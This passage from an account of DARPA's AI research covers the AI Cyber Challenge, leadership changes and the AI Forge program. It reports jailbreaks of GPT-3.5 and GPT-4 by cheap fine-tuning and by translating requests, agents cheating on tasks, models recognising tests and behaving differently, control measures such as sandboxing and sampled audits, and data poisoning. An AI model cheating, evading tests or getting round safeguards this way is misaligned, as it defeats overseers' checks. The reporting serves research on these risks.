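Fisher gave no budget in her account of AI Forward. Tompkins's 2022 figures work out at an average of between six and seven awards per topic, each worth up to $1 million. At that rate, three topics would cost roughly $20 million at most, about a hundredth of AI Next's budget. Fisher also expected program managers to use the workshop papers to develop larger programs.

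### Language models and the third wave

DARPA kept its three-wave scheme for AI after ChatGPT appeared. Turek, who put language models in the second wave, told DefenseScoop that the third wave had become even more important, because a system that doesn't understand the context of a goal may pursue it in ways that cause harm. The November 2024 slides still use the term "3rd-wave AI". Neither Turek, Fisher nor Tompkins called for changing the scheme in these statements.

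Turek's description of the third wave differed a little from the older ones, however. He said it would combine the rules of the first wave with the statistics of the second, and also understand context. This description defines the third wave partly by how engineers build it, as with the first two, and makes it easier to say why a chatbot trained only on statistical patterns does not belong.

The wave scheme left open whether companies could reach the same goal just by building bigger models. Turek explained this idea, known as the scaling hypothesis, to CSIS. A language model learns to predict the next word or part of a word. Researchers have measured how its predictions improve as they add data and computing power, and supporters argue that to keep improving, the model must develop an internal picture of the world. Turek doubted that this guaranteed human-level intelligence, but said he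 had never been so uncertain about the right technical approach and that DARPA should invest in several possibilities, including that language models would succeed.

By November he and Fisher were firmer, writing, "We don't believe the scaling hypothesis is all you need." Part of their evidence was a study in which only 12% of GPT-4's plans worked. That was already a weak basis for a long-term bet, and later models have become far better at planning. Some of that improvement came from training models to reason step by step, as OpenAI had begun to do with o1 that September, so the improvement doesn't show that size alone was enough.

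Their evidence about control was more relevant to the military, because an enemy would have good reason to manipulate a model. Researchers had bypassed the safety training of GPT-3.5 by training it further on ten examples, at a cost of 20 cents. Translating a forbidden request into a less widely used language raised the chance of bypassing GPT-4's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. A more capable model is not necessarily harder to manipulate in this way.

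DARPA's own research had made some progress on reliability by then. Its program on deceptive inputs had produced new defenses, some with researchers at Google, and passed tools to the Pentagon's AI office. Assured Autonomy had progressed to testing on a real plane a learning-based system for avoiding other aircraft. These guarantees applied to particular kinds of system, and nobody had anything similar for a large language model.

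### The AI Cyber Challenge

Tompkins cited the AI Cyber Challenge to AFCEA as an example of what DARPA was doing about the misuse of AI. Perri Adams, a DARPA program manager, designed the prize competition, which was launched in Las Vegas in August 2023. Entrants competed to build systems that automatically find and fix flaws in open-source software, the freely shared code on which power plants, banks and much other infrastructure depend.

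It was also the agency's main experiment in working with the companies that make language models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI gave the competitors access to their models, and the Open Source Security Foundation helped DARPA choose realistic software. The companies could learn about a use for their models that they might later sell. The arrangement also let DARPA plan research in a field that changes every few months, because competitors could switch to better models as they appeared.

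The idea came partly from a study that I2O described to researchers in 2023. In the study, ChatGPT, with no special preparation, found and repaired flaws about as well as purpose-built tools. It most often answered that it needed more information, and it fixed considerably more flaws when given that information.

Turek expected the best entries to combine language models with older, rule-based methods of analyzing programs. Software suits both because it has statistical patterns and exact logical rules. None of the teams in DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge had used machine learning, according to Gregory Allen, who interviewed Turek at CSIS.

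The final took place in August 2025, after Tompkins had left. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won the first prize of $4 million. Trail of Bits, a New York security company, won $3 million, and Theori, a team from the United States and South Korea, won $1.5 million. Team Atlanta's system was the kind of hybrid Turek had expected, pairing language models with established techniques such as fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs to make it fail.

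By DARPA's count, the finalists' systems found 54 of the organizers' planted flaws and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. The planted flaws give a better measure of performance, because nobody knows how many real flaws the systems missed.

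## McHenry and Winchell, 2025 and 2026: the change of leadership and what followed for AI

Tompkins left DARPA in January 2025, the month Donald Trump returned to the presidency. Coleman had also left when a new president took office, four years earlier. Rob McHenry, the deputy director, ran the agency until May 2025.

There is little public record of McHenry's views on AI from those months. In February, Kathleen Fisher, still head of I2O, spoke for DARPA at a demonstration of its security tools, as Albon (2025) reported in *DARPA touts 'formal methods' for nipping cyber disasters in the bud*. Fisher said the Defense Department had a "learned helplessness" about software flaws and spent billions repairing systems after attacks. She wanted it to prevent such flaws with formal methods, or mathematical proof. DARPA had used them between 2012 and 2016 to secure aircraft software, and in a 2017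 demonstration hackers failed to break into an autonomous Boeing helicopter. Few military programs had adopted the tools since.

DefenseScoop's *Trump administration picks new DARPA director* (2025) reported the choice of McHenry's successor on 8 May. Stephen Winchell took the oath as the agency's 24th director on 20 May, according to DARPA (2025), and McHenry became deputy director again. DARPA still listed Winchell as director in late July 2026.

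### An engineer from Project Maven

Winchell is a physicist and former submarine officer. He came from the Strategic Capabilities Office, another Pentagon technology office, where he led the AI and autonomy portfolio. Before that he was chief engineer of Project Maven, the drone-footage project that Google had declined to renew. His team prepared the data for software that found and classified objects in video, radar and infrared images, and built ways of checking how well it worked, according to Zoldi, in *Is Your Tech Vision Crazy Enough?*

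No other director since 2017 had a background quite like Winchell's. Walker had worked on hypersonic flight, and Tompkins was a geologist. Coleman, the closest match, was a technology executive who knew AI and microelectronics. Winchell had probably encountered firsthand the problem Tompkins described to senators in 2022, that models trained on tidy commercial data fail on military data. His résumé doesn't show what he would choose to fund.

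### What Winchell has said about AI

Winchell said little about AI in his early speeches. At an aerospace conference in 2025, he talked mostly about ships and aircraft, according to GovCIO's *DARPA Chief Outlines Unmanned Military Tech Advancements* (2025). Even when describing the Defiant, an uncrewed ship, he said the "real focus" was on making it easy to build and maintain, more than on its steering software.

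On 3 May 2026, he spoke at the GEOINT Symposium, a conference on intelligence from maps and images. By Zoldi's account, he recalled that DARPA had made a $2 billion bet on AI in 2018, and credited its 130 programs with laying the groundwork for today's commercial and military AI. Highnam had reported in 2019 that DARPA issued ten calls for proposals in eight months. At that pace, starting 130 programs would have taken almost nine years, so the figure probably includes some that were already running. The credit is also generous, because companies built today's language models by scaling up second-wave methods, whose limits DARPA had hoped to overcome with a third wave.

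Walker had justified the bet by arguing that no amount of training could prepare a machine for every eventuality. That argument has held up poorly. Anthropic (October 2026), in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, described how an internal Claude model found, with no human input, the core of an algorithm for the logic problem 3-SAT. The algorithm refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that solving 3-SAT takes exponential time. The model's training data could not have covered the answer, because nobody knew it. But a mathematical problem doesn't change while the model works on it, and other people can check the proof, whereas a soldier in combat can rarely count on either. Walker's other complaint, that nobody could guarantee how these systems would perform, has held up better. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security startup Gray Swan (December 2026), reports the company's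 own tests of how often AI agents cheat on tasks. Across 25 scenarios, the rates ran from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Cheating differs from the failures Highnam showed senators, such as a classifier misreading a panda as a gibbon, because an agent that cheats may understand the task well enough to find a way around it.

Winchell told the GEOINT audience that DARPA was working on what the companies that build the most capable models cannot or will not do, rather than competing with them. This work included running AI a thousand times faster, using far less electricity, and verifying a model's behavior with formal methods. Speed and efficiency were already goals of AI Next, and formal verification was already a goal of Assured Autonomy. Formal verification is much harder to apply to a general-purpose model than to an aircraft, because nobody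 has defined a misleading answer as exactly as engineers can define the limits within which a helicopter must fly. Common sense, an ambitious goal of AI Next, is missing from Zoldi's account of the speech.

Winchell also mentioned a program he had approved three weeks earlier, on how groups of AI agents can reach agreement and stay secure. It may be Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence, which draws on control theory and game theory and for which DARPA sought proposals in 2026. He described an experiment inside the agency that tests a program manager's judgment against a team of experts using AI to do the same work faster. Zoldi reports no result. If the team did better, DARPA would have reason to rethink its reliance on hiring individual experts and backing their ideas.

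### Who speaks for military AI in Congress

Walker, Highnam and Tompkins all testified to Congress about DARPA's AI research. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, testified at two hearings on military science and technology in May 2026, but Winchell testified at neither. According to Michael (2026), the other witnesses at the House hearing on 14 May were the heads of the Defense Innovation Unit and the Pentagon's AI office.

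Five days later Michael told senators that he had cut the department's list of critical technologies from 14 to six, one of which was "applied artificial intelligence". He had also brought DARPA and five other organizations together under his leadership to reduce duplication (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities*, 2026). He did not say in his opening statement whether this changed what DARPA's director could decide alone. As his main evidence of progress on AI, he said that 1.4 million of the department's 3 million members had tried its generative tools, up from 80,000.

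The senators, too, were more interested in using commercial AI than in developing what comes after it. Joni Ernst, who chaired the hearing, asked how the military was working with the leading AI companies. Elissa Slotkin said private companies were leading this wave of technology and that she understood China to be 6 to 12 months behind. Ernst said China was "rapidly closing the gap".

### AI Forge

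The largest statement of DARPA's AI research agenda under Winchell is AI Forge, a joint program with the National Science Foundation (NSF), with a third partner in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the government's standards institute. DARPA's 1 June announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), sets the goal of AI that is more reliable and predictable when the stakes are high, understandable to its operators, and secure against an enemy.

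The idea for AI Forge came from the White House. In July 2025, *America's AI Action Plan* called for a program led by DARPA, with CAISI and NSF, on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. AI Forge has the same leader, partners and subjects. This origin is unusual because DARPA's ideas usually come from its program managers, although one of them, Matthew Marge, runs AI Forge and has been its main public voice. The June announcement quotes him and NSF's Erwin Gianchandani, but not Winchell.

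At a workshop in January 2026, eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies agreed on which problems to work on. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the resulting report, sets out 15 of them for university teams, five in each of three areas. DARPA plans to revise the list every six months.

Interpretability means making a system's behavior understandable to people. Many current methods show only that some feature of the input mattered to a decision. DARPA wants researchers to find which mechanism inside the model caused the decision and to predict how that mechanism will behave under stress. This revives the hardest goal of the Explainable AI program that Walker described in 2018. Other teams would work without looking inside the model, tracing failures that emerge only after a long series of actions. DARPA also wants explanations produced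 automatically, but warns that these could become "fluent but unfaithful narratives" that lead people to trust a system too much.

DARPA defines AI control as building systems that "reliably execute human intent". It wants models that recognize when a task exceeds their abilities and stop to ask for guidance. In case they fail to, it also wants safeguards that assume an agent may be untrustworthy, such as a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the agent can reach. Checking every action in advance would make the agent too slow, so the report suggests holding only high-stakes actions for approval, monitoring the rest afterward and auditing samples of them. DARPA does not specify who decides which actions are high-stakes, or whether a person has to approve them. Those choices matter for Walker's view that a human should make the lethal decision, because the report also calls for systems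 that act faster than traditional human oversight allows.

Such agents are hard to test because a capable one may learn to recognize a test and behave differently. DARPA's approach is to change conditions abruptly during the test, probe for deception, and estimate the risk of rare disasters as well as average performance.

The work on adversarial robustness addresses the supply-chain problem that Gu and colleagues demonstrated with their doctored stop signs. A small, fixed number of manipulated files can plant a hidden weakness in a model. DARPA thinks checking everything in a training set drawn from the internet is probably impossible, so it asks for ways to limit the damage from bad data. It also wants to secure models that keep learning in the field, which an enemy could slowly corrupt through the data they learn from. The report "takes the position" that the benefits of such learning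 outweigh the risks, because periodic retraining is often too slow. Nobody can properly weigh those benefits against the risks until researchers know how well the defenses work.

DARPA justifies the program by arguing that companies neglect these problems because solving them offers no immediate commercial payoff. The argument fits some of the 15 problems better than others. Few businesses need an agent that can work across several levels of secrecy without leaking information between them, but any company selling agents has a reason to stop criminals from hijacking them.

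### How the projects work

Riverside Research, a nonprofit, administers the program. According to GovSignals, which hosts its online portal, selected university teams pitch their ideas, a governing council chooses among them, and Riverside negotiates the contracts. Each project lasts 12 months, compared with 18 for an AI Exploration award, and ends with a demonstration to the council. The AI companies are supposed to contribute models and computing power on a scale that universities can't afford.

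On its *AI Forge* program page, DARPA cites nearly 130 responses to its request for information from universities as proof of an "urgent, nationwide demand", but the responses are better evidence that universities want the money and the computers. DARPA also tells companies there that they can "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI systems. It needs their expertise, but this could give them influence over the tests the military uses to judge their products.

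Some people who work on AI safety welcomed the program. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called it "a crucial step" toward government and military use of alignment research, which aims to make AI do what people intend.

By late November 2026, GovSignals listed a second set of challenges, reduced from 15 to nine and grouped into four areas. The new area, AI assurance, covers checking scientific results from systems with more knowledge than human experts, and deciding whether a system can still be trusted as its mission changes. The control area has a new challenge on AI systems that carry out research and development by themselves.

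### What happened to "trustworthy" and to ethics

The AI Forge report still uses the word "trustworthy", mostly as an ordinary adjective. DARPA now promises more broadly that officials will be able to use advanced AI with "justified confidence". That is close to Fisher's earlier aim of AI that people would be right to trust.

The emphasis on ethics has declined more. In 2024, Fisher and Turek divided trust into competence, interaction with people, and ethical behavior. The 15 challenges cover competence at length and interaction with people in part, but none is about ethical behavior. The report also leaves out describing social norms and values for machines, a popular theme at the AI Forward workshops. It does not mention ELSI, though that doesn't show that DARPA has ended its ethical reviews, which examine individual programs and need not appear in a research agenda. The report doesn't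 mention the three waves either, but it still uses the word "brittle."

I2O, the office behind much of this work, also changed. Patrick Lincoln, who had led computing research at the nonprofit institute SRI, including work on formal methods, took over the office in October 2025, according to DARPA's *Patrick Lincoln*. When the office went back to its old name the following May, DARPA gave it the job of "building the future of artificial intelligence", along with cybersecurity, privacy and the resilience of supply chains and power grids. DefenseScoop's *Why DARPA just renamed and reshaped 2 key technology offices* (2026) described the change as part of a wider shift at DARPA, which was adding faster deployment of AI to its long-term research. The spending behind that shift is hard to trace, because neither the AI Forge announcement nor Zoldi's account of Winchell's speech gives a current total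 for AI to compare with Walker's $2 billion.

In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office. The order did not mark a technical milestone, and researchers normally use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that surpass human-level general intelligence. DARPA's page on AI Forge still used "AI" in late October. A month later the program's portal displayed CAISI's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, above research areas still called AI interpretability and AI control.
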